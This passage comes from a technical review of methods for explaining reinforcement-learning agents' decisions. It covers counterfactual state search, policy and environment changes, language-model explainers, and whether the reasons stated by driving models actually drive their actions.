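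Suppose the pole is leaning 11.5 degrees to the left and turning left at 50 degrees per second. A time step lasts 0.02 seconds, so the pole will pass the 12-degree limit at the next step whichever way the agent pushes. Now suppose the pole is instead turning right at the same speed, and that the policy would then push right. The two states differ in a single feature, but no sequence of actions leads from one to the other.

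*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) points out that a state can also look very different and still be a few actions away, especially if some features change on their own.

How much this matters depends on what the person wants to know. The statement "Had the pole been turning right, the agent would have pushed right" reasonably describes what the policy responds to, even if it is too late to keep this pole from falling, but it is useless as advice on how to get the agent to push right.

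### Drawing an altered game screen

When the state is an image, changing pixels one at a time tends to produce noise. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) trained a network to draw altered screens for agents that play Atari games. Their method needs a screen, an alternative action, access to the agent's network and a large record of the agent's play. It produces a new screen and a map that highlights the changes.

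The search takes place in a compressed version of the agent's internal summary of the screen:

minimise ‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − π(b | z))

Here z₀ is the summary of the actual screen, z is an altered summary and π(b | z) is the probability of the foil. Raising this probability from 0.5 to 0.99 lowers the second term from −0.69 to −4.6, which offsets some added distance from z₀. A generator then produces a screen from the new action probabilities and a description of the original screen that contains as little information as possible about the agent's choice.

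In one Space Invaders example, removing an enemy changed the agent's action from moving left and shooting to moving right. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, one drawing contained two submarines, although no screen in the generator's training data did. Each drawing is also a single frame, while the agent acts on four consecutive frames, and the procedure never checks what the agent would do if given the new screen.

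Thirty people rated how real various screens looked on a scale from 1 to 6. The drawings averaged 4.00 and the real screens 4.97. Olson and colleagues found no statistically significant difference, but that is not good evidence that the two look equally real when the averages are almost a point apart.

In their main study, the researchers asked 60 people to tell a flawed Space Invaders agent from a normal one. They had trained the flawed agent with its own ship hidden from view, but it scored about as well as the normal agent. Participants watched a video of each agent, studied ten explanations for each, and said which agent was flawed and what it could not see. For half the participants, the explanations used the generated screens. For the other half, each explanation used the most similar real frame, out of 25 million, in which the agent had acted differently.

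| Explanation | Found the flawed agent, video only | Found it after the explanations | Named the flaw after the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated screens | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Real frames | 63% | 47% | 17% |

Nobody in the group with generated screens had named the flaw from the videos. The real frames were plausible but often very different from the original, with rows of enemies added or removed. The drop from 63% to 47% was not statistically significant. So in this study, imperfect generated screens that stayed close to the original were more useful than real frames.

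The ship never moved in any of the screens generated for the flawed agent, which gave participants a simple clue. This may be partly due to the set-up. Olson and colleagues used a different generator setting for the flawed agent to make its changes easier to see, so the agents were not the only difference between the two sets of screens. They also showed the foil that required the largest change, because smaller changes often left the screen looking the same.

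Huber and colleagues' *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) sorts recorded states by the action the agent took and trains a generator to translate a state from one group into another. This removes the need to look inside the agent.

### Searching for states the agent can reach

Gajcin and Dusparic's RACCER starts from the current state and looks for a sequence of actions that leads to a state where the agent picks the foil. It needs the policy and a simulator, and it returns both the altered state and the route to it. The program scores a sequence of actions A from state s by

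L = αR + βF + γS

R is the number of actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. F is 1 minus the probability that the agent would take those actions itself. S is 1 minus the probability that the agent picks the foil on arrival. The program estimates that probability by running the sequence several times. α, β and γ are weights. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a two-step route uses actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.6, and the agent picks the foil after 9 of 10 runs. Then F = 1 − (0.8 × 0.6) = 0.52 and S = 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The program builds a tree of possible futures, spending more time on branches that have scored well, and keeps the best state in which the policy picks the foil.

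For an agent with Q-values, the probabilities in F come from the softmax formula, which is sensitive to the scale of the rewards. Q-values of 45 and 41 become probabilities of 98% and 2%. If a designer divided every reward by ten, the Q-values would be 4.5 and 4.1, which become probabilities of 60% and 40%. RACCER could then select a different answer, even though the agent would make the same choices as before.

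Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with *GANterfactual-RL* in two small worlds. In a five-by-five grid, the agent has to line up with a dragon and shoot it, while trees and walls that block the way can grow back. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a grid where it may get stuck on ice.

| | Grid: GANterfactual-RL | Grid: RACCER | Lake: GANterfactual-RL | Lake: RACCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that produced a state | 100% | 75.4% | 100% | 80.75% |
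| States possible under the rules | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| States where the agent picks the foil | 58% | 100% | 46% | 100% |

About half of the generated states were therefore false answers, because the agent would not have picked the foil in them. RACCER's 100% is guaranteed, since it discards any state in which the agent would not pick the foil. The baseline was also designed for images, not small grids.

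RACCER's missing answers are often informative. Of the 123 failures in the dragon grid, 80 involved an action that a well-trained agent would never take, such as moving left when the dragon is in the rightmost column. If the search was thorough, saying that nothing that could happen from the current state would make the agent move left properly answers the question. The other 43 failures, 8.6% of all requests, were real misses.

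In a user study with 121 people, participants saw altered states for two agents and then predicted 20 actions without help. Those who saw RACCER's states got 76% right, compared with 71% for the baseline. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to about one extra correct prediction per person. No group made predictions without first seeing explanations. Participants also had to say which agent suited someone who wanted to keep costs down and which suited someone in a hurry. They chose correctly 53% of the time with RACCER and 59% with the baseline, both close to the 50% expected from guessing. They did not rate RACCER's explanations as significantly more actionable, although reachable states are supposed to be actionable.

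### Four methods on one bike-sharing system

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* puts these methods into one software library, EARL, and tests them on a simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme. A PPO agent reads 38 features and decides how many bikes to move between five stations. The library includes two newer versions of RACCER, which use an evolutionary algorithm. RACCER-Advance searches the agent's possible futures, while RACCER-Rewind goes back several steps and changes past actions. RACCER-Rewind suits cases like the agent that turned right because of a key it had picked up earlier.

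| | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER | RACCER-Advance | RACCER-Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per explanation | under 1 ms | 191 s | 35 s | 71 s |
| Share of features changed | 69% | 31% | 57% | 59% |
| Plausible states | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All four methods found an answer for 99 of the 100 states tested, but the test did not specify a foil, so any change of action counted, even moving six bikes instead of seven. Meeting that standard is much easier than explaining why the agent did not send bikes to a particular station.

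GANterfactual-RL needed about 50,000 seconds of training before it could generate explanations. RACCER-Advance, at 35 seconds per explanation, could produce more than 1,400 in that time, so training a generator saves time only for someone with many questions about one fixed policy. Once trained, the generator is fast enough that a program could discard the implausible 18% of its outputs and generate replacements.

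Even RACCER's answers changed about 12 of the 38 features on average. A reader would struggle to tell which of the 12 affected the agent's choice and which changed only because time had passed. The evaluation did not include users, so it cannot show whether people would find such answers helpful.

### Changing the rules of the task

Sometimes an agent acts as it does because of a rule of the task, and changing the state will not reveal that rule. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms*, Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues (2022) look for the smallest change to the environment that makes the agent behave as an observer expected. Their program needs the agent's learning algorithm, a symbolic description of the task, the expected actions in some states and a list of permitted changes. It returns a sequence of these changes.

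In one example, an observer expects a taxi to drive straight to its passenger, but the taxi goes somewhere else first. The program lets the taxi drive through walls and retrains the agent, but the taxi still makes the detour. The program then removes the need for fuel and retrains the agent again. This time the taxi drives straight to the passenger, so the observer learns that the taxi had been going to the petrol station.

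The same approach could explain why a cart-pole agent at the far left of the track pushes right even though the pole is falling left. If an agent trained on an endless track pushes left in the same position, then the first agent pushes right because of the track's edge.

Retraining takes a lot of computation, and the number of possible combinations doubles with each permitted change. Finkelstein and colleagues therefore start each new agent from the original policy and test changes in groups, discarding a group if it has no effect. In tests on 12 environments, the fastest version matched the expected behaviour in at least 84% of the relevant states. An exhaustive search matched it more closely but took up to nine times as long. The observers in these tests were simulated planners with incomplete knowledge of the task, so the results do not show whether people would understand the explanations.

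Retraining on the altered task produces a new agent, so the answer describes what the task rewards and what the algorithm tends to learn, but not necessarily how the original network chooses. If an engineer removed the lamp from the cart-pole task and retrained the agent, the new agent would learn to follow the pole and behave just as before. The engineer could then conclude that the lamp had never mattered, even if the original agent had relied on it.

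### Changing the policy

Deshmukh and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, keep the task and alter the agent. Their method, COUNTERPOL, takes a policy π₀ and a target return, and looks for the smallest change to the policy that reaches the target:

minimise |J(π) − R_target| + k · D_KL(π₀ ‖ π)

J(π) is the policy's average return, k is a weight, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the action probabilities have moved. If an agent pushes left with probability 0.88, lowering that to 0.80 gives a divergence of about 0.02, and lowering it to 0.50 gives about 0.33. The program averages the divergence over the states it visits.

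The penalty can keep the policy so close to π₀ that it never reaches the target. The program therefore replaces π₀ with the current policy every few updates. This makes distant targets reachable, but the penalty then limits only the change since the last replacement, so the final policy may differ from the original more than it needs to.

In the cart-pole task, the researchers started from three policies and aimed for three returns. The table gives the return reached, with the number of policy updates in brackets.

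| Starting return | Target 50 | Target 250 | Target 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 236 | 49 (278) | 245 (10) | 451 (303) |
| 368 | 48 (108) | 246 (1,340) | 454 (69) |
| 500 | 56 (833) | 246 (721) | 452 (557) |

The program always got within 10 of the target. Deshmukh and colleagues note that nearer targets generally needed fewer updates, but starting from 368, the program needed 12 times as many updates to reach 250 as to reach 50.

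The output is a new policy, and someone still has to work out how it differs from the original. In LunarLander, the original agent had a return of about 50, dropped quickly halfway down and landed near the right-hand flag. The version with a target return of 100 descended evenly and landed further left, between the flags, while the one with a target of 0 fell freely and landed outside them. These comparisons suggest what to fix, but the researchers did not test whether other people would notice the same differences.

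Deshmukh and colleagues prove that if the target is the highest possible return, their method has the same objective as a standard family of training methods that improve a policy in small steps. Finding the least change that would make an agent reach that return is therefore the same as training it further.

COUNTERPOL's target is a return, so it does not directly answer "What would have to differ for you to push right?" Rachum and colleagues propose replacing the return with a measure of behaviour, such as the probability of pushing right in a chosen set of states. They caution that several policies may be equally close to the original, so one result should not be treated as the only explanation.

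### States unlike anything in training

A policy network returns an action for any input of the right size, including states the agent could never reach. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) divides states into those the agent visits under its own policy, those only some other policy would visit, and those no policy can reach. For a good cart-pole agent, a pole at 11 degrees belongs in the second group, since a less skilled agent would often let it tip that far.

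Researchers tested an agent on Amidar, an Atari game in which the player earns points by travelling along every line of a grid. In one test, they filled in a single line segment before the game began, which cannot happen in normal play. This left the agent at least as close to finishing the level, but its reward fell by a factor of about ten. If a search had returned that screen as a counterfactual state, it would have correctly identified the agent's action there, but the agent's behaviour on that screen was a poor guide to how it normally plays.

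One safeguard is to run the agent from the altered state and compare the return it earns with the return it predicted. Witty and colleagues use this gap to measure how well an agent copes with unfamiliar states. A large gap suggests that the agent's estimates are unreliable in that state, but a small one does not prove that its choice there is typical. Another option is to have the agent reach unfamiliar states through play. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* describes work by Frost and colleagues, who guide an agent to diverse, unseen states and show users what it does next.

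Excluding every impossible state would hide some faults, however. The lamp in the modified cart-pole task always agrees with the pole, so a search limited to reachable states can only find ones where both have changed. To learn which one the agent follows, an engineer has to create states that never occur in the simulator, where the pole falls left but the lamp shows right. The agent's action in one such state could be arbitrary. But if it followed the lamp in nearly all of a thousand such states, with the cart and pole in ordinary positions, chance would be a poor explanation, and the engineer would have good reason to expect the agent to make mistakes when the lamp fails.

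## Using a language model to question the policy

The methods described so far accept questions only in a narrow form. Hayes and Shah's program matches fixed templates, ASQ-IT offers menus, and RACCER requires a state and a foil that it can search for. A language model can take a question in ordinary words, choose a method, run it and describe the result. The model is separate from the policy and receives only what other programs pass to it, such as states, actions and simulated runs.

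### One question, start to finish

*TalkToAgent*, mentioned earlier for its foil policies written as code, is a system of this kind. It was tested on the quadruple-tank system, a standard control problem in which two pumps feed four tanks and the two upper tanks drain into the two lower ones. Each pump affects both lower tanks. A soft actor-critic agent sets the two pump voltages every 20 seconds to keep the lower tanks at target levels that change from time to time.

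An operator might ask what would happen if a simple on-off controller replaced the agent between 4,000 and 4,200 seconds. The controller would run pump 1 at 8 volts whenever tank 1's error was negative and at 1 volt otherwise, and it would set pump 2 the same way from tank 2's error.

GPT-4.1 handles the question in five roles, each with its own instructions. As coordinator, it chooses among five tools. One estimates how much each state variable contributed to an action, one simulates the future and breaks down the reward by kind and time, and three simulate alternatives. For this question, it should choose the tool for alternative policies and fill in the time interval.

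The model, in the coder role, then writes the on-off rule as a short Python program that turns a state into two voltages. The system runs this program in the simulator for the ten steps, then returns control to the agent. If the code crashes, the debugger role reads the error message and suggests a fix. If the code runs, the evaluator role compares the run with the operator's request and rejects it if the two don't match. The system allows up to ten attempts.

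Finally, the explainer role receives the plots, a description of the tanks and a limit of about 200 tokens (roughly 150 words). According to the published answer, the on-off controller makes the level in tank 1 drop sharply below its target and the level in tank 2 overshoot, and it earns less reward than the agent.

The other two kinds of alternative need no new code. If the operator names a voltage, the simulator holds it for the whole interval. If the operator asks for "more conservative" behaviour, the coordinator turns the phrase into a number α, and a formula smooths the agent's voltages:

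a′ₜ = a′ₜ₋₁ + α(aₜ − a′ₜ₋₁)

Here aₜ is the agent's original voltage at step t and a′ₜ is the new one. If the agent raised the voltage from 2 to 8 and kept it there, α = 0.3 would give 3.8, 5.1 and 5.9 volts over the next three steps. For "opposite" behaviour, a similar formula reflects each voltage around the starting one, so a rise from 5 to 7 becomes a fall from 5 to 3.

As written, these formulas modify the voltages from the original run. A cautious human operator would also respond to the new water levels, so the simulation may not show what the person had in mind.

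### How often the system picks the right tool

The researchers prepared 90 questions, 20 for each of four tools and 10 for the policy tool, and ran the test ten times. GPT-4.1 chose the right tool 97.5% of the time when its instructions included a few worked examples and 96.6% without them. The smallest model tested, GPT-4.1-nano, chose correctly 88.7% of the time with examples and 85.0% without. Most errors involved requests such as "keep the same action", which more than one tool could have handled. GPT-4.1 also filled in the details, such as α and the time interval, correctly every time. But the researchers wrote the questions to fit the five tools, and an operator may ask questions that don't fit them.

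For code, the researchers tried ten policy requests in seven separate runs, with and without the debugger. They report that the debugger significantly reduced the number of attempts and failures, but the paper shows the counts only in a bar chart. Without the debugger, the coder often repeated the same error, usually a mismatch in the shape of the data.

The researchers counted a success when the code ran and the evaluator, a language model, found no error, so the failure counts depend on that model's judgement. They did not measure how often the evaluator accepts a wrong policy or rejects a right one. In one example, it flagged that pump 2 had not gone to 1.5 volts when the level in tank 4 exceeded 0.7. The paper lists 0.6 as the upper limit for that tank, so the rule may never have applied.

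### Guessing the foil

The operator's question about the on-off controller includes an alternative, but many "why" questions do not. When asked why he robbed banks, the bank robber Willie Sutton is said to have replied, "Because that's where the money is." His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything at all.

In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) studied how people fill in the missing foil. They gave 200 people 15 short scenarios, such as one in which Sally opens a window in a hot room. One group chose which of three alternatives they thought the questioner had in mind. Three other groups judged what might happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead.

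The last judgement correlated best with the chosen foils, at 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what might happen next. In one version, Frank wants cooler air and the air conditioning works better than the window. Before the event, a reader might expect Frank to act, but once Sally has opened the window, the natural question is why she didn't turn on the air conditioning.

Language models were less reliable at the same task. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with the most common human choice in 12 of the 15 scenarios, GPT-5.2 in 10, and two small models in 6 and 5. Guessing would match the most common choice in 5 scenarios on average. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people may need to state the foil when they question a chatbot.

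The cart-pole agent has only one alternative to pushing left. But someone who asks why the tank agent raised pump 1 might be comparing that with leaving it alone, raising pump 2, or waiting. The choice of tool can determine which comparison is made without anyone noticing. *TalkToAgent*'s tool for ranking state variables measures each contribution against an average state, so it implicitly compares the action with the agent's average voltage. For a person who wanted to know about pump 2, the answer would be accurate but wouldn't address their question. A system could avoid this by restating the question with the alternative included ("Why pump 1 rather than pump 2?") before running any tool.

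### A correct simulation with the wrong reason

Even when the system reads the question correctly and simulates the right policy, its answer can include a reason that the simulation does not support. The answer about the on-off controller attributes the controller's poor results to "aggressive switching" between 1 and 8 volts, but another result in the same paper suggests a different cause. At 4,020 seconds, the agent set pump 1 mainly according to the error in tank 2, and pump 2 mainly according to the error in tank 1. The operator's controller paired each pump with the tank of the same number. It therefore differed from the agent in both its switching and its pairing, and one simulation cannot show which difference caused the poor results. Running an on-off controller with the pairing reversed would help to separate the two effects.

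In another example, the agent's action briefly moves tank 1's level away from its target before bringing it back. A user asks why the agent doesn't do the opposite to prevent this. According to the paper's discussion, the opposite action immediately reduced the effect in tank 1 but made it worse in tank 2. The full answer printed in the supplement says the opposite action amplifies the effect and destabilises both tanks, and doesn't mention the improvement in tank 1 that the user had asked about.

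*TalkToAgent* has no role that checks the explainer's sentences against the plots. The researchers assessed the wording only by discussing examples, so it is not known how often the explainer gives unsupported reasons.

### Explaining from a surrogate

A designer can instead restrict the information given to the language model. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) fit a decision tree to an agent's observed states and actions. For a given state, their program extracts the path through the tree, which is the list of tests that lead to the action. The language model then writes an explanation from this path and a description of the task.

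In Zhang and colleagues' main test, a medic and an engineer search a building for victims, some of them under rubble. Under a "rescue" rule the engineer clears rubble on sight, and under a "search" rule it explores every room first. In some states, the engineer takes the same action under either rule, but its next action differs. The researchers used hand-written rules instead of trained policies so that they would know the true reason for each action.

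In these ambiguous states, GPT-4 identified the strategy correctly in 90% of cases under either rule when it received the decision path. When it received a sample of recorded states and actions instead, it was right 60% of the time for rescue agents and never for search agents. With neither, it was right 70% of the time for rescue agents and again never for search agents. It apparently assumed that any agent near rubble was there to clear it, which is a reasonable guess given the task but wrong for search agents.

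Each of these percentages comes from only 20 explanations. The decision path helped much less with details. For search agents in ambiguous states, GPT-4 identified the specific goal, such as which room the agent was heading for, only 35% of the time. When a rescue agent was about to complete a goal, GPT-4 correctly predicted its next action in 40% of cases with the path and 75% with the recorded behaviour. The path contains only the tests relevant to the current action.

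Zhang and colleagues also counted invented details by hand. Explanations based on the decision path contained far fewer. Those based on recorded behaviour sometimes contained more than those based on no evidence about the agent, since a long record gives a language model more material to misread.

In a study with 29 people, participants predicted the agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were about 14 times higher with the path-based explanations than with those based on recorded behaviour, and 4 times higher than with no explanation, which suggests that the explanations from recorded behaviour were worse than none. The path-based explanations also did much better than the same path printed as a list of tests, so the language model's wording itself helped.

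But participants did not significantly prefer the path-based explanations to the misleading ones. In interviews, some said that an explanation that didn't fit this agent could still be valid for another. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably detect invented facts. Their estimate is too imprecise to establish this, since it is compatible with people detecting almost no invented facts or detecting them quite well. The result still gives no reason to rely on readers to catch errors.

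Restricting the language model to the tree does not correct errors in the tree. If a tree fitted to the lamp-following agent tested the pole instead of the lamp, the language model would write a fluent explanation about the pole, and every detail would be supported by the evidence it received.

### Letting the language model run experiments

A simulator can supply evidence that recorded behaviour lacks. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents AXIS, in which a language model chooses which experiments to run. The model can add or remove a vehicle in a driving simulation, force one to take a different action, or look up what a vehicle was doing at a certain time. It drafts an explanation after each result and stops when it decides it has enough information, or after ten rounds.

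One user asks why vehicle 0 moved into the left lane. The answer from the model DeepSeek-R1 is that vehicle 0 was avoiding vehicle 1. The answer cites two experiments in which vehicle 0 stayed in its lane, one where vehicle 1 did not make its manoeuvre and one where vehicle 1 was absent.

The researchers tested five language models on ten scenarios with up to three questions each. The vehicles followed planning algorithms, not trained policies. A sixth model, Claude 3.5, scored each explanation from 1 to 5 by comparing it with an expert's. It then used the explanation to predict the vehicle's goal and next action from four options. The table gives the scores without and with AXIS.

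| Language model | Correctness | Goal predicted | Action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for every model, but the comparison favours AXIS. For each question, the researchers chose from up to ten AXIS drafts, using the one Claude had scored highest for correctness and quality, whereas the language model working alone had only one attempt. Some of the gain would therefore appear even if the experiments did not help.

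The prediction results are more mixed. With no explanation, Claude correctly predicted the goal 56% of the time and the action 53% of the time. For two of the five models, the AXIS explanations made Claude's action predictions less accurate than they were with no explanation. The percentages have standard errors of about 10 points.

AXIS can choose poor experiments or misread their results. Llama sometimes removed a vehicle it had not considered before, then based its whole explanation on that result and ignored the earlier ones. DeepSeek-V3, which made less use of the two most informative experiments, had the lowest correctness score. AXIS does not check that a stated cause matches an experiment the model ran, but a person could do so using the saved queries and results.

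The available experiments also limit which causes AXIS can find. None of them could separate the lamp from the pole, for example.

### Training an explainer to be informative

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, train the language model itself to explain an agent's decisions. The model is given the events leading up to a decision but not the decision, which stops it from simply restating the decision. It writes out the reasoning it predicts led to the decision. Other language models then read the events and the explanation, and estimate the probability of each action. Each sentence of the explanation is rewarded by how much it raises the estimated probability of the action the agent took. If that probability rises from 0.3 to 0.5 after one sentence and to 0.9 after the next, the sentences receive rewards of 0.2 and 0.4.

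The readers' estimates are noisy stand-ins for human judgements, so Yang and colleagues do not use them directly as rewards. They train a flow-matching model, which learns to turn random numbers into realistic scores. Training pairs a list of random numbers z₀, one for each action, with a list z₁ of the readers' scores. The model φ sees a point between them and learns the direction from one to the other:

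zₜ = t·z₁ + (1 − t)·z₀

minimise ‖(z₁ − z₀) − φ(t, zₜ)‖²

To produce scores for a new explanation, the trained model starts from new random numbers and follows these directions from t = 0 to t = 1. Its training data includes only cases where the readers picked the right action.

The paper includes a theorem that this process recovers human judgements from the readers' noisy ones if the initial random numbers have the same spread as the noise. The theorem cannot be right as stated. If the spreads are equal and the model fits perfectly, the model reproduces the readers' scores, including their noise, and those scores differ from the human ones according to a lemma in the same paper.

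The experimental results do not depend on the theorem. On decisions from StarCraft II battles, GPT-4o inferred the agent's action from the explanation 76.4% of the time, compared with 64.0% when the explainer was trained directly on the readers' scores and 72.2% with the best alternative training method. Accuracy fell to 66.2% when the researchers removed the layer that lets the reward model attend to the text of the events and explanation, so most of the gain seems to come from attending to the text rather than from removing noise.

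Some explanations named the action outright. Masking those statements reduced accuracy only to 74.3%, so the rest of the text also indicated the action. People also rated the method highly, but they judged explanations of mathematics problems, not of agents.

The reward does little to prevent invented reasons, because it favors any explanation that leads a reader to the action the agent took, whether or not the agent chose it for the reason given. And in almost a quarter of the StarCraft cases, the explanation led GPT-4o to an action the agent did not take.

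A later method, *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rewards explanations according to the predicted chance that a reader will decide correctly. It aims to improve the reader's decision rather than to explain an agent's choice. If an agent acted badly, the text that best helped the reader decide might leave out why the agent acted that way.

### Good reasons for bad actions

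Language models can be especially misleading when the agent has made a mistake. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, studied an agent that adjusts electricity generation to match demand. The explainer does the same job as the ones above, although the agent was not trained by reinforcement learning. The explainer receives the agent's estimate of demand, the forecast and the action, and writes one sentence about why the agent acted.

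The researchers picked cases in which the agent adjusted generation in the wrong direction although its planner rated an action in the opposite direction higher. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the action in 16 of 20 cases, and Gemini did so in 19 of 20. The models cited correct figures, but they attributed the action to motives such as caution about cost or a wish to smooth out demand, and nothing in their input showed that the agent had taken these into account.

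Raval and colleagues asked the models why the agent chose the action, which assumes it had a good reason, and told them to avoid the mathematics. They did not try a neutral question, such as whether the action fitted the data. They also did not record how they selected the 20 cases, so the rates may not be typical. They suggest making the explainer compare the action with the next-best one, but have not tested this.

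A more cautious design uses the language model to interpret the question but not to produce the reasons. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), the language model turns a question such as "When will you push left?" into a database query. An ordinary program then groups the matching records and fills in a template with the conditions they share. The researchers also tried having three language models write the explanations, but these left out some of the information and made mistakes in presenting the rest.

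An answer built from the template cannot contain an invented motive, but it can still be wrong if the query is wrong or the summary is too coarse. Terra and colleagues measured the effect of coarse summaries by turning the answers back into rules. In the cart-pole task, with each variable labelled only "low" or "high", the rules matched the trained agent's action in about 73% of recorded states on average. When the rules controlled the cart, they earned about 17% of the highest reward recorded in that task.

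## Agents that state their own reasons

Some agents produce language as well as actions, so a person can read an agent's reasons without using a separate explainer. An agent can learn to do this by imitating what people say when they do the same task.

### Borrowed reasons in Frogger

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, tried this with the arcade game Frogger, where a frog crosses a busy road and then a river full of floating logs. They recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played and collected their spoken reasons for 225 moves. They used these to write a grammar, a set of rules that produces a similar sentence for any move in any situation. A neural network of the kind used to translate languages then learned to turn the game state and the move into such a sentence.

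In situations held out from training, the network's sentence matched the right grammar rule between 69% and 80% of the time, depending on the map. Always using the most common rule would have matched 17% to 20% of the time. The score counts a sentence as right if a person might have said it after that move, and takes no account of the agent's own calculations.

The researchers then showed 53 people three robots that behaved identically. One gave the translated reasons, one announced its moves ("I will move right") and one displayed numerical values. People ranked the robot that gave reasons highest and the one that displayed numbers lowest, although the numbers were closest to what a value-based agent computes. Ehsan and colleagues call their method rationalisation because it explains behaviour as if a human had performed it, and they acknowledge that the explanation may not reflect how the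 agent decides.

In a larger study, *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) collected over 2,000 spoken reasons from 60 players and trained two translators. One received only the 7-by-7 block of squares around the frog, which was enough for a Q-learning agent to play well. The other received the whole board. When 65 people compared the results, 48 had more confidence in an agent with the whole-board reasons, and 15 preferred one with the small-block reasons. But a whole-board reason may cite a log outside the small block, which cannot have influenced an agent that sees only that block.

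Human players made the moves in these comparisons, so the sentences did not describe an agent's decisions. One participant still felt that the whole-board reasons gave "a much better picture of why it is making those decisions". Such sentences may help a newcomer see what matters in the game, but they are poor at revealing faults in an agent. People playing the cart-pole task watch the pole, so a translator trained on them would explain the lamp-following agent's pushes by the fall of the pole.

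### Reading answers out of an agent's memory

In *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) instead drew answers from the agent's internal state. Their agent explores a simulated room and earns a reward the first time it reaches each object. At the end of the episode, a second network, the decoder, receives the agent's internal state and a question such as "What shape is the red object?", and produces a one-word answer.

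Training normally adjusts every network that contributed to an error. Das and colleagues stopped the decoder's error signal from reaching the agent, so the decoder learned to read the agent's state without the agent learning to store anything for it.

The researchers compared an ordinary agent with two that also learned to predict what they would observe next. One of these, SimCore, had to generate the future images. The decoder named the right shape 72% of the time from SimCore's state, but only 4% of the time from the ordinary agent's state, which was no better than a decoder that received the question and no images. Accuracy reached 96% when the researchers also used the decoder's training signal to train the agent.

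A correct answer therefore shows that the agent's state holds information about the shape, even if the object is no longer in view. It is weaker evidence when the answer is easier to guess. SimCore also scored 72% on whether an object was present, but answering without images scored 63%. Accuracy also depends on the decoder, since deeper decoders extracted more from SimCore's state, up to 12 layers. No decoder could recover the shape from the ordinary agent's state.

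None of this shows that the policy uses the shape when it chooses where to go. The reward is the same for a chair as for a teddy bear, and the ordinary agent explored well even though a decoder found no shape information in its state. SimCore collected more reward, but so did the other predictive agent, and decoding shape from that agent's state was no more accurate than chance. To show that the policy uses shape, a researcher would have to alter the part of the state that encodes it and see whether the agent takes a different route.

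### Words and actions from one model

In newer agents, the same model produces both the words and the actions. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's agent for 3D game worlds, which is built on the company's Gemini language model. The agent talks with users, reasons by writing text to itself, and can walk somewhere to find the answer to a question. A person can check its answer about an object by looking at the object, but its reason for walking there is harder to check.

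Vision-language-action models for cars and robots take in camera images and produce both text and movements. Wayve's LINGO-2, announced in 2024, drives a car and comments on its driving. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) first writes a short reason and then plans the car's path for about the next six seconds. For example, it might write that it is moving right because a stopped truck blocks the left of the lane. It learns first from examples of driving with written reasons and then through reinforcement learning.

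Alpamayo gives its reason before it plans the car's path, but the reason may not cause the path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the part of Alpamayo that plans the path reads the language model's intermediate results for the whole sequence, which includes the images and the car's recent motion as well as the reason. The path can therefore depend directly on the images.

Words and actions can be related in three basic ways, and a researcher can tell them apart by replacing one while keeping the scene fixed:

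| Relation | If someone replaces the words | If someone replaces the action |
|---|---|---|
| The words follow from the action | The action stays the same | The words change |
| The action follows from the words | The action changes | The words stay the same |
| Both follow from the scene | The action stays the same | The words stay the same |

The Frogger translator belongs in the first row because it takes the move as an input and would give a reason for any move it received. A driving model can fit both the second and third rows, because its path can depend partly on the words and partly on the images.

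Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, give a formal version of the second row. If z is the last statement before the action a, and o is what the cameras show, they require

p(a | do(z = z′), o) = p(a | z′)

where "do" means that someone replaces z with z′ by hand. The images are missing from the right-hand side, so they may affect the action only through the words. Taken literally, this is too strict for a car, since "turn right" does not specify where the kerb is. A more workable requirement would be that the words settle the manoeuvre and the images supply the details.

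The condition also does not require the stated reason to match the action. A car that always turned right after writing "left" would satisfy it. A useful stated reason has to affect the action and describe it correctly, and these two requirements need separate tests.

### Agreement without influence

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, ran both tests on driving models in a simulator. They first checked whether the car sped up, held its speed or slowed down when the model's text called for it. The driving of one model, ORION, matched its text in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scenario and the distance to the hazard. For Alpamayo 1.5, a successor to Alpamayo-R1, the match rate fell as low as 13% when the car was approaching a stopped car. Some of the mismatches occurred because the car had braked early and was already crawling while the text still called for it to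 slow down.

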